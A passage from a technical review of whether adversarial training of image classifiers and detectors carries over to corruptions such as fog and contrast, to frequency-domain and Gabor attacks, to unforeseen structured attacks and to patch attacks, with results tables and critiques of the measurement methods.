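where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho=0.1$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, noise of length 2.4 crosses the boundary only 1% of the time. Noise of length 5.3, the most severe in the benchmark, crosses about 15% of the time. Moving the boundary slightly further away thus buys a lot of protection against random noise, but an attacker needs to move the image only 0.1 in the right direction.

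This protection is weaker for noise in a band where the network is sensitive. If random noise of fixed length is confined to a share $q$ of all frequency coefficients, and these hold a share $s$ of the gradient's energy, then to first order its typical effect on the loss is $\sqrt{s/q}$ times that of noise of the same length spread evenly over all frequencies. For example, if half of the gradient's energy lay in 1% of the coefficients, noise confined to them would have about seven times the effect. Adversarial training could therefore make a network more robust to pixel noise but less robust to low-frequency noise, if it concentrated the gradient enough at low frequencies.

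Noise augmentation also protects against noise, but the network can adapt to a single noise level, a problem that adversarial training avoids. When Kireev and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every training image, the network's loss was higher on images with less noise than on images with about that amount. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to only half of the images reduced the problem and raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training achieved lower accuracy than this, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

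### Newer robust models

The penalty seems to persist in later networks. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) tested many adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10-C and found that they failed on fog and contrast at the highest severity. Architectures that were more accurate under attack also tended to be more accurate on every corruption except contrast. The paper compares adversarially trained networks only with each other, so it can't show how much adversarial training itself lowered their accuracy on fog.

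*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assessed 706 robust models, including leading ones from RobustBench. Accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on corrupted images well for most corruptions, but less well for noise, fog and contrast. A robust model with higher clean accuracy is therefore not reliably more accurate in fog. Evaluations that report only an average over corruptions can miss this. Some recent work, including *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), still uses such averages.

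Li and colleagues also tested models on images that the weather or the camera had already corrupted and to which an attacker then added the worst perturbation within the usual budget. For CIFAR-10 models trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was on average 30 points lower on foggy images than on clean ones, and 32 points lower on low-contrast images. Gaussian noise reduced it by only 9 points on average, though it fell by 46 points for one training method. On ImageNet, a 10-point improvement in robust accuracy on clean images went with an improvement of only about 1 point on foggy images.

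Some of the loss on low-contrast images would happen even to a network that contrast didn't affect at all. Adding $\delta$ to an image whose contrast has shrunk by a factor $a$ gives

$$m + a(x-m) + \delta = m + a\left(x + \frac{\delta}{a} - m\right)$$

which is a low-contrast version of the original image with the larger perturbation $\delta/a$. At one-fifth of the original contrast, an attack of 8/255 is as strong as an attack of 40/255 on the original. The 32-point drop is therefore not a measure of how badly these models handle low contrast alone. Fog also hides contrast, so the same is probably true of part of the 30-point drop.

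Good average-case results don't imply worst-case robustness either. Li and colleagues attacked two leading models from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, including one from Kireev and colleagues' work on small budgets. That model classified 94.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.1% under an attack with the standard budget of 8/255. The accuracy of the leaderboard's top model, CARD-Deck, fell from 96.5% to 1.0%.

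## Does robustness carry over to structured attacks with no standard norm limit?

Adversarial training gives some protection against many worst-case attacks outside the L-p ball, but a model that does better on L-p tests isn't reliably better against these other attacks. The amount of protection is hard to state because studies limit the attacker differently. Some limit is needed, since otherwise an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Researchers may penalize distortion, confine the attack to a set with a different shape from the L-p ball, or let the attacker adjust only the settings of a simulated fog or warp.

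### Attacks on amplitude and phase

Pixel attacks tend to add fine noise, which may make convolutional networks look weaker than transformers. To compare the two without this bias, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built an attack that can edit an image's Fourier transform directly. If the transform of an image $X$ has amplitudes $M$ and phases $\phi$, the attacked image is

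$$X' = \mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{\mathrm{clip}_{0,\infty}(M \otimes \delta_{\mathrm{mag}})\, e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\mathrm{phase}})}\right\} + \delta_{\mathrm{pixel}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $\otimes$ is elementwise multiplication. The attacker can multiply each amplitude by a factor, add an angle to each phase, add a number to each pixel value, or combine these changes. The clipping keeps amplitudes nonnegative and pixel values between 0 and 1.

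A given phase shift changes a wave's Fourier coefficient in proportion to the wave's amplitude. If the amplitude is $M$, a shift of $\theta$ radians changes the coefficient by $2M|\sin(\theta/2)|$, which is about 10% of $M$ for a shift of 0.1 radians and never more than $2M$. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, so shifting every frequency by the same angle produces a mainly low-frequency perturbation.

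No norm ball limits the attack. The attacker instead minimises

$$\lambda \cdot L_2(X', X) - L(f(X'), y)$$

where the first term measures the distance between the two images, $L$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the price of distortion. Kim and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000,000 and plotted the attack success rate against image quality. Their main measure of quality was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

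$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{mean squared change})$$

At 40 decibels, the typical change per value is 0.01, or two to three of the 255 brightness steps. At 30 decibels it is about eight steps.

The tested networks had no adversarial training. The pixel attack worked best against two ResNets, while the phase attack worked best against most of the transformers. The phase attack mainly changed high frequencies when the target was ResNet-50 and low frequencies when it was a transformer. The networks' relative robustness sometimes depended on the strength of the attack. For instance, the transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to strong amplitude and phase attacks, but some were no longer more vulnerable when the changes were very small.

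The phase attack's success against transformers also reveals a weakness in the pixel attack. A pixel attack can produce any image that a phase change can, with the same penalty. With a perfect optimiser, it would always find a trade-off at least as good as the phase attack's, so it must have missed the worst case. The phase attack had a similar problem on ResNet-50, where it worked better when confined to the highest frequencies than when it could use all of them. These comparisons therefore partly measure how easily an optimiser finds damaging perturbations, and a test that uses only pixel attacks may overstate a transformer's robustness.

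### Adversarially trained networks under these attacks

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, ran the same attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks that resist L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. These networks served as a comparison for a defence that cleans images before classification. The table gives their accuracy on random samples of 512 images.

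| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ViT-B, ordinary | ViT-B, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 63.9% | 80.5% | 67.8% |
| Amplitude | 13.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% | 65.4% |
| Phase | 12.7% | 49.6% | 1.9% | 66.0% |
| Amplitude and phase | 9.7% | 41.0% | 0.5% | 63.7% |
| Pixel | 1.2% | 29.5% | 0.2% | 63.3% |
| All three | 1.0% | 29.5% | 0.1% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against every attack. Under the amplitude attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 75% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the ordinary one. The robustness gained from training against small pixel changes therefore carried over to attacks that edit the spectrum.

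The pixel attack did more damage to the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than the amplitude or phase attack, but this doesn't mean the network is especially robust in the frequency domain. A Fourier coefficient is a complex number, so changing its amplitude moves it towards or away from zero, and changing its phase moves it at a right angle to that. For small changes, each of these attacks therefore has only about half as many dimensions to search as the pixel attack. By the earlier rule for random subspaces, either attack would need a perturbation about 1.4 times as long as the pixel attack's to have the same effect.

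The table probably exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training, because the attack doesn't use perturbations of equal size on every network. Amerehi and Healy fixed $\lambda$ at 50,000. Suppose that the penalty is proportional to the squared length of the perturbation, with price $c$, and that the loss is roughly linear with gradient $g$. The attacker then maximises

$$g \cdot \delta - c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

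and the best choice is $\delta = g/(2c)$, which raises the loss by $\|g\|_2^2/(2c)$. The length of the perturbation is proportional to the length of the gradient. If adversarial training makes the gradient a fifth as long, the attacker also uses a perturbation a fifth as long, and the loss rises by only one twenty-fifth as much. With perturbations of equal size, it would rise by a fifth as much.

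This might explain why the adversarially trained ViT-B lost only 4.5 percentage points under the pixel attack. It may have withstood large perturbations, or the attacker may have avoided them because of their size. Plotting attack success against PSNR, as Kim and colleagues did for ordinary networks, would help show which explanation is right. The current results show that protection carries over, but not how much of it would remain at equal distortion.

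### An ellipsoid built from localised waves

Kouni and colleagues return to a fixed perturbation set but change its shape. They describe perturbations with Gabor patterns, each a wave multiplied by a smooth window that fades with distance from a chosen position. The match between a perturbation and a pattern shows how strongly the perturbation varies at a particular frequency near that position. A DCT coefficient, by contrast, describes a wave that spans the whole image.

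Their collection of patterns, called a Gabor frame, has more patterns than are needed to describe an image, so the patterns overlap. Let $\Psi$ be the matrix that computes the match between a perturbation $\delta$ and every pattern, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix of positive weights. The attacker may use any $\delta$ in the set

$$\left\{\delta : \delta^{T} M_D\, \delta \le r^2\right\}, \qquad M_D = \Psi^{*} D\, \Psi$$

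where $\Psi^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $\Psi$. If $M_D$ were the identity matrix, this would be an ordinary L2 ball of radius $r$. In general it is an ellipsoid, a ball stretched in some directions and squeezed in others. Along an axis where $M_D$ has eigenvalue $\mu$, its radius is $r/\sqrt{\mu}$. The attacker can make large changes in directions to which the weighted patterns respond weakly and only small changes where they respond strongly. The weights in $D$ are lower for patterns that largely duplicate others.

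The attack is a version of PGD that projects onto this ellipsoid. Each step uses the real part of the matrix and moves in the direction of $M_D^{-1}g$, which emphasises the long axes of the ellipsoid.

Kouni and colleagues tested how often perturbations computed on one model fooled another. They compared their attack with AutoAttack and with a Fourier-based version of PGD, both limited to an L-infinity ball. Some of the models from RobustBench combined adversarial training with other defences, such as smoothing. The table gives the average success rate over pairs of different models.

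| Models | L-infinity budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 4/255 | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench | 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, RobustBench | 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 8/255 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench | 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, RobustBench | 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

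When transferred from a source model at the smaller budgets, the Gabor attack was about twice as successful as AutoAttack against the robust models. But the two attacks had almost the same success rate when the attacker could use the target's own gradients. AutoAttack isn't designed to produce transferable perturbations, since it stops working on an image as soon as the source model misclassifies it.

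The researchers define success as the share of adversarial examples that fool the model, but don't specify whether that includes images the model already misclassified. This makes the success rates hard to interpret. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks in Amerehi and Healy's study misclassified between 25% and 36% of clean images. If the models here had similar error rates and those errors counted as successes, AutoAttack's 30.9% could consist almost entirely of images that were misclassified before the attack.

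The counting rule matters less for the comparison between attacks, because all were used on the same models. If 30% of the images were already misclassified and counted as successes, the Gabor attack would have fooled about 48% of the remaining images instead of 63%, still far more than AutoAttack did. But the rule could hide some of the benefit of adversarial training, because robust models usually make more errors on clean images than ordinary models.

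### Whether equal volume makes the attacks comparable

As mentioned earlier, Kouni and colleagues matched the ellipsoid's volume to that of the ball, which fixes only the product of the radii, and therefore their geometric mean. The attacker's power depends on a different average. If the ellipsoid has radii $r_i$ and the gradient has components $g_i$ along its axes, the largest first-order increase in the loss is

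$$\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2 g_i^2}$$

For a gradient of fixed length spread evenly over the axes, this is proportional to the root mean square of the radii. The root mean square is larger than the geometric mean unless all the radii are equal, so stretching an L2 ball without changing its volume makes the attack stronger, even against a model that is equally sensitive in every direction.

If half of the ellipsoid's radii become four times as long and the other half a quarter as long, the volume stays the same but the loss increases 2.8 times as much. An L-infinity ball also allows a larger increase in the loss than an L2 ball of the same volume, by a factor of about 1.6 if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, but an ellipsoid stretched this much would still give the stronger attack.

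The published settings suggest that the ellipsoid is very stretched. For ImageNet, they allow only two frequencies in each direction, one constant and one that alternates from pixel to pixel, and the window is as wide as the image. If the patterns wrap around at the edges, as is usual for discrete Gabor frames, they respond strongly to very low and very high frequencies but hardly at all to those in between. The attacker could then make much larger changes at the middle frequencies than an L2 ball of the same volume would allow.

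Doubling the budget gave results that are another reason for caution. AutoAttack's success rate against robust CIFAR-100 models rose from 44% to 65%, but the Gabor attack's fell slightly, from 85% to 84%. On ImageNet, the Gabor attack's success rate stayed at about 63%. If the size of the ellipsoid had been the main limit on the attack, doubling it should have helped. The 20 optimisation steps or the range of valid pixel values may have limited the attack instead, or the original budget may already have been large enough that increasing it made no difference.

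On the paper's example images, the Gabor attack had a higher structural similarity score than AutoAttack, which is some evidence that its success doesn't come simply from making the images look worse. A few examples can't establish this for the whole test set, though, and average perturbation lengths would be more useful. The experiment shows that structured perturbations can transfer well between robust models, but not that these models are weaker against Gabor perturbations than against pixel perturbations of the same size.

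### Optimised fog, snow and warps

Instead of choosing a norm for the pixels, an attacker can optimise the settings of a simulated effect. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that the defender shouldn't use during training. The original version from 2019 contained an L1 attack and five structured ones:

- Fog uses an algorithm that builds a cloudy pattern from coarse to fine detail, and the attacker optimises its parameters.
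- Snow adds small flakes, whose brightness and direction the attacker chooses. The optimised flakes were fainter than those in heavy random snow, but did more damage.
- Gabor noise covers the image with localised waves, and the attacker adjusts properties such as their orientation and bandwidth.
- JPEG changes the DCT coefficients of small blocks, with an L-infinity limit on the coefficients instead of the pixels.
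- Elastic warps the image by moving its contents along a smooth field of small displacements.

A limit of 8 means something different for a warp than for snow. The researchers therefore compared each model with models trained on the same attack. For attack $A$ at six sizes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$, they defined a score called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_k \mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

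Acc is the accuracy of the tested model, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by training against $A$ itself. A score of 50 means that the model is half as accurate under attack as the models trained against $A$. Using six sizes keeps the result from depending on one convenient choice. In one test, a network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist small warps well but failed against large ones.

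They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 against L-infinity attacks of different sizes. The last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

| L-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity attacks | Score against L2 attacks | Average unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
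| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training with a small budget tripled the average score against unforeseen attacks. Raising the budget beyond 8/255 made the networks better against L-infinity attacks but worse against unforeseen ones. Someone who tested only L-infinity robustness would have chosen the network trained at 16/255, although the one trained at 4/255 was better against unforeseen attacks and on clean images.

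L2 training worked better, with an average unforeseen score of up to 50.7. The network with that score had a clean accuracy of 76.8%. A larger L2 budget lowered clean accuracy to 68.3% but barely changed the unforeseen score, which was 50.5. Low clean accuracy therefore can't explain why the L-infinity networks became so much weaker at large budgets. Those networks seem to have specialised in the kind of perturbation they were trained on.

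L2 training substantially improved the score against every unforeseen attack, including warps and Gabor noise, which look nothing like L2 perturbations, except fog. Adversarial training thus does poorly against fog whether the fog is random, as in the corruption benchmarks, or optimised against the network.

Training on more varied images helped against optimised fog, as it did against random fog. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised ResNet-50's fog score from 15.8 to 28.6 and its average score on unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, without adversarial training. However, it left the JPEG score at 1.8, so varied images are not a general substitute for adversarial training.

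### A larger set of unforeseen attacks

An expanded version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* has 19 attacks, eight of which form its main test. Four of these are new types. "Wood" overlays rings made from sine waves, "glitch" shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars, "kaleidoscope" adds coloured polygons and "pixel" makes parts of the image blocky. The researchers checked with human viewers that the images kept their meaning at medium strength. At that strength, they report these accuracies on ImageNet:

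| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 budget 5 | ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 39.1% | 23.8% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 34.4% | 47.9% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 21.4% | 12.9% |
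| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 30.2% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 23.1% | 12.8% |
| Average of eight attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 19.2% | 22.3% |

Adversarial training improved ResNet-50's accuracy under all eight attacks, but some of the gains were tiny. Gabor noise is the attack most like a large band-limited perturbation, because each of its waves occupies a limited range of frequencies. Under this attack, both adversarially trained ResNets classified fewer than 3% of images correctly. In the 2019 results, however, L2 training helped substantially against Gabor noise. The researchers had since changed how the attack works, and the earlier tests required the attacker to make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

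The two adversarially trained ResNets differed most on JPEG, and geometry may explain part of the difference. The DCT preserves L2 length, so an L2 ball has the same shape in pixel coordinates as in DCT coordinates. An L-infinity ball is a cube aligned with the pixels, while the JPEG attack searches something close to a cube aligned with the DCT patterns. The corners of the DCT cube can extend far outside the pixel cube, as they did in Liao and colleagues' attack on DCT coefficients. But geometry can't explain the whole difference, because the ConvNeXt trained with L-infinity attacks did almost as well on JPEG as the ResNet trained with L2 attacks.

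A model can resist some structured attacks without being robust to L-infinity attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 4/255, compared with 58% for the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base. Yet it was more accurate than ConvNeXt-base against elastic, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel and Gabor attacks, and less accurate against JPEG, wood and snow. It is also a larger, newer network with more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. DINOv2, a large vision transformer without adversarial training, had the highest average in the same results, at 27.7%.

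### Does better L-p robustness predict better protection?

Li and colleagues examined this question across hundreds of robust models. They used L-p attacks with a different norm or a larger budget, as well as four unforeseen attacks of other kinds. ReColor changes an image's colours, and StAdv warps its shape. PPGD and LPA limit the perturbation by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's internal activations.

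For each attack, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's robustness to that attack from its robustness to the L-p attack used in training. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line explains. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, R² was close to zero for LPA and StAdv and low for PPGD. Robustness to ReColor, however, rose fairly reliably with L-p robustness. When the unforeseen attack was another L-p attack, R² was always above 0.7.

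One possible reason for the difference is how much each attack changes pixel values. A small limit on colour shifts also limits the change at every pixel, so ReColor may stay fairly close to the trained ball. A warp limits how far each part of the image moves. If $V$ is the displacement at a point $p$, the warp changes the image there by approximately

$$\delta(p) \approx \nabla x(p) \cdot V(p)$$

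where $\nabla x$ is the rate at which the image changes from place to place. In a plain area of sky, the gradient is close to zero and the warp has almost no effect. At a sharp edge, even a small displacement can change a pixel by far more than the L-infinity budget. A smooth, slowly varying warp can therefore create a perturbation with plenty of high-frequency detail, because the detail comes from the edges in the image.

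L-p training could still give some protection against warps despite the near-zero correlation. All the models in the comparison were already robust to L-p attacks, so the correlation shows only whether extra L-p robustness helps. A ResNet-18 with ordinary L-infinity adversarial training averaged 19.1% accuracy over the four attacks that have no L-p limit. The two corruption-robust models with almost no L-p robustness, including the one Kireev and colleagues trained with a small budget, scored 0.0%. These scores and the ImageNet-UA results suggest that the first gains in L-p robustness help considerably and later gains may help little.

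L-infinity robustness can be a poor guide to robustness against unforeseen attacks. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest L-infinity robustness, 70.7%, averaged 35.8% over all six unforeseen attacks, two of which were L-p attacks. A model that ranked 70th, with 53.8% under the standard attack, averaged 46.2%. It was trained with hypersphere embedding, a method Li and colleagues consider promising. But the same pattern would appear if an attack did a poor job of finding perturbations that fool this model, so the result needs checking with stronger structured attacks.

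Making models larger also improved robustness to the trained attack much more than robustness to unforeseen ones. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to estimate how a model with perfect L-p robustness would perform on the six unforeseen attacks. For L-infinity training, they predicted an average accuracy of only 52% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for L2 training on CIFAR-10, they predicted 35%. These figures are rough because no existing model is close to perfect and the lines fit some attacks poorly. They still suggest that improving scores on the usual L-p tests won't be enough to achieve high robustness to structured attacks.

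Robustness to structured attacks can carry over even less to L-p attacks. A ResNet-50 trained only against StAdv warps classified 86.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.1% under the standard L-infinity attack. One trained only against ReColor classified 8.5% correctly under the same attack. Both did worse over the four attacks without L-p limits than the smaller network trained with ordinary L-infinity PGD, even though each had trained on one of those four.

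## Does robustness carry over to patches and other localised changes?

Training against small changes to a whole image gives weak and inconsistent protection against stickers and other localised changes. Training on localised changes works much better for image classifiers, and some defences come with a proof that no patch below a certain size changes the answer.

A patch attack replaces part of an image. If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

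$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $\delta$ can contain any valid colours. The attacker optimises $\delta$ and may also choose where the patch goes. The limit is on the patch's area, because a large enough patch would simply hide the object. Some attackers design a patch for one image, and others design a universal patch that works on many.

### The spectrum of a patch

Cutting a pattern down to a small region spreads each of its frequencies over a range of neighbouring ones. The spread is about $d/w$ cycles per image for an image $d$ pixels wide and a patch $w$ pixels wide, so a single pixel covers the whole spectrum. A perturbation has to be roughly as wide as the image to stay within about one cycle per image of a chosen frequency, so a small patch cannot be confined to a narrow frequency band.

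Larger patches give the attacker more choice over the spectrum. In an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide, confining a change to a 50-by-50 patch spreads each frequency by only about 4.5 cycles per image, out of a possible 112, so the spectrum depends mostly on what is in the patch. If the patch adds the same amount to every pixel it covers, about four fifths of the energy lies at frequencies of up to four cycles per image in each direction, which account for 81 of the 50,176 Fourier coefficients. If the patch adds random noise instead, those 81 coefficients contain only about 0.16% of the energy on average.

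Softening the edges concentrates the energy further at low frequencies. A blob that fades from its centre like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 pixels is also about 50 pixels across, and 98% of its energy is below six cycles per image. A smooth patch can therefore be both localised and low-frequency. Attackers who print their patches have a reason to make them smooth, and *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that they use a total-variation loss, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

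One defence tries to separate patches from images by their spectra. It assumes that a few Fourier coefficients describe most of the image and that the attack changes only a few pixels. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with 8×8-pixel patches. The network still misclassified 97% of attacked images, or 91% when the defence worked on smaller blocks, possibly because a patch with smooth content also needs few Fourier coefficients, so the defence may keep it as part of the image.

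### L-infinity training against glasses and stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested adversarially trained models against digital simulations of three attacks that people could carry out with printed objects: adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames, small stickers on a stop sign, and a universal patch anywhere in the picture.

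The glasses experiment used a network that recognised ten people with 98.9% accuracy, and the frames covered 6.5% of each image. The most robust adversarially trained network had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It classified fewer than 40% of images correctly under strong attacks, and its accuracy on clean images fell below 70%.

L-infinity training had worked on these faces, but against a different kind of perturbation from the frames. When Wu and colleagues attacked the networks with ordinary L-infinity PGD at 8/255, a network trained with budgets that rose in stages to 16/255 kept 74% accuracy, while the undefended network scored zero. By the earlier first-order estimate, if the gradient were spread evenly over the image, frames of this size could raise the loss up to twice as much as an L-infinity attack of 8/255.

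The stop-sign results were also poor. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended network recognised 25% of the signs and the best L-infinity network 42.5%. The test set had only 40 images, so the difference is seven signs. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, recognised 62.5% of the stop signs but stayed below 20% against the glasses.

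### Training on occlusions

Wu and colleagues then trained networks on the worst rectangle they could find for each image. They slid a grey rectangle over the image to find the position with the highest loss, then used PGD to choose the rectangle's pixel values. In a faster version, they used the gradient to pick a few promising positions and tried the grey rectangle only there. The rectangles covered about 10% of each face image and 5% of each traffic-sign image.

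This occlusion training raised accuracy on the attacked stop signs to 90.5%. The next table shows accuracy under universal patches of different sizes for the best version of each kind of training.

| Images | Patch area | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | Occlusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | none | 99.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Faces | 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| Faces | 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% |
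| Faces | 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| Traffic signs | none | 98.4% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| Traffic signs | 5% | 75.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| Traffic signs | 10% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 88.4% |
| Traffic signs | 20% | 33.1% | 51.1% | 72.3% |

On faces, L-infinity training made the network much worse against the two smaller patches, but on traffic signs it helped against all three sizes. The datasets are small and the networks old, so the result on faces may not be typical, but it shows that a model trained for L-infinity robustness can be less robust to patches than an undefended one. On ImageNet, *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) found that ready-made patches reduced the accuracy of both ordinary and robust models. Those patches had been optimised on other models, so they give only an approximate test.

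Robustness from occlusion training carried over to patches twice as large as the training rectangles on faces, and to patches shaped like triangles and hearts. It carried over poorly to L-infinity attacks. At 8/255, the occlusion-trained face networks scored zero, the same as the undefended one. The occlusion-trained traffic-sign networks scored between 39% and 47%, compared with 25% for the undefended network and 87% for an L-infinity-trained network. Choosing occlusion training over L-infinity training would therefore sacrifice much of the robustness to L-infinity attacks.

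### Choosing where the patch goes

Rao and colleagues also trained on patches, but let the attacker move them during optimisation. After each change to the patch's pixel values, the attacker tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most, if any does.

The experiments used patches of 8 by 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Half of the images in each training batch were clean. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the reported error rates. The attacked columns show accuracy under the attack that optimises the patch's location, with 33 restarts per image.

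| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random content | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial, fixed location | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial, random location | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial, optimised location | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

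Training on patches with random content gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, so the network had to be trained on patches designed to fool it. Unlike L-infinity training, patch training didn't reduce clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean ones. Their patches also couldn't cover the central 10 by 10 pixels, which probably made the task easier because the middle of the object always remained visible.

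The benefit of optimising location is less certain than it looks in the table, because optimisation requires more computation. When Rao and colleagues instead doubled the number of training attack steps at random locations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 64.3%, compared with 54.9% for full location optimisation, with less than half as many passes through the network. On traffic signs, a less compute-intensive form of location optimisation still did better than random locations for the same amount of computation, with 89.6% accuracy compared with 80.0%.

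The strength of the test attack also made a large difference. The CIFAR-10 network trained with optimised locations scored 75.6% when the attacker had 50 steps and three restarts, but 54.9% under the much longer attack in the table.

### Patches on object detectors

Object detectors find and label the objects in a picture, and an attacker can try to make them miss a person. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary training, L-infinity training and their own method, PBCAT, on three detectors. They tested one patch attack, AdvPatch, and two attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, that cover a person's clothing with adversarial patterns. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

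| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | L-infinity | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | L-infinity | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | L-infinity | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
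| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

L-infinity training again helped in some cases and hurt in others. It improved Faster R-CNN under all three attacks, but it nearly halved FCOS's score against AdvPatch and left DN-DETR with no defence against adversarial clothing. It also protected Faster R-CNN against the clothing patterns better than ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of which were designed for patches.

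PBCAT adds a strong perturbation in small patches on the objects in each training image, and a weak one of at most 4/255 over the whole image. Training on square patches alone gave Faster R-CNN a score of 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below the ordinary detector. Adding the weak perturbation raised the score to 72.8. Placing the strong perturbation only where the gradient was largest raised it to 77.6, and more than doubled the scores against adversarial clothing.

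The failure of training on patches alone is surprising given the results for classifiers. This failure may be partly because the training patches could change each value by at most 64/255, a quarter of the full range. Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that much larger training patches reduced robustness, perhaps because they hid too much of the object.

*REAP* (2022) reported more encouraging results for adversarial training. It attacked adversarially trained traffic-sign detectors with patches from other models and with a new patch for each image. All of these attacks had limited success, and the researchers tentatively concluded that the robustness was real. Robustness also varies between detectors. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) tested 280 patches on 28 detectors and found the recent YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 families the most robust.

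### Proving that no patch can change the label

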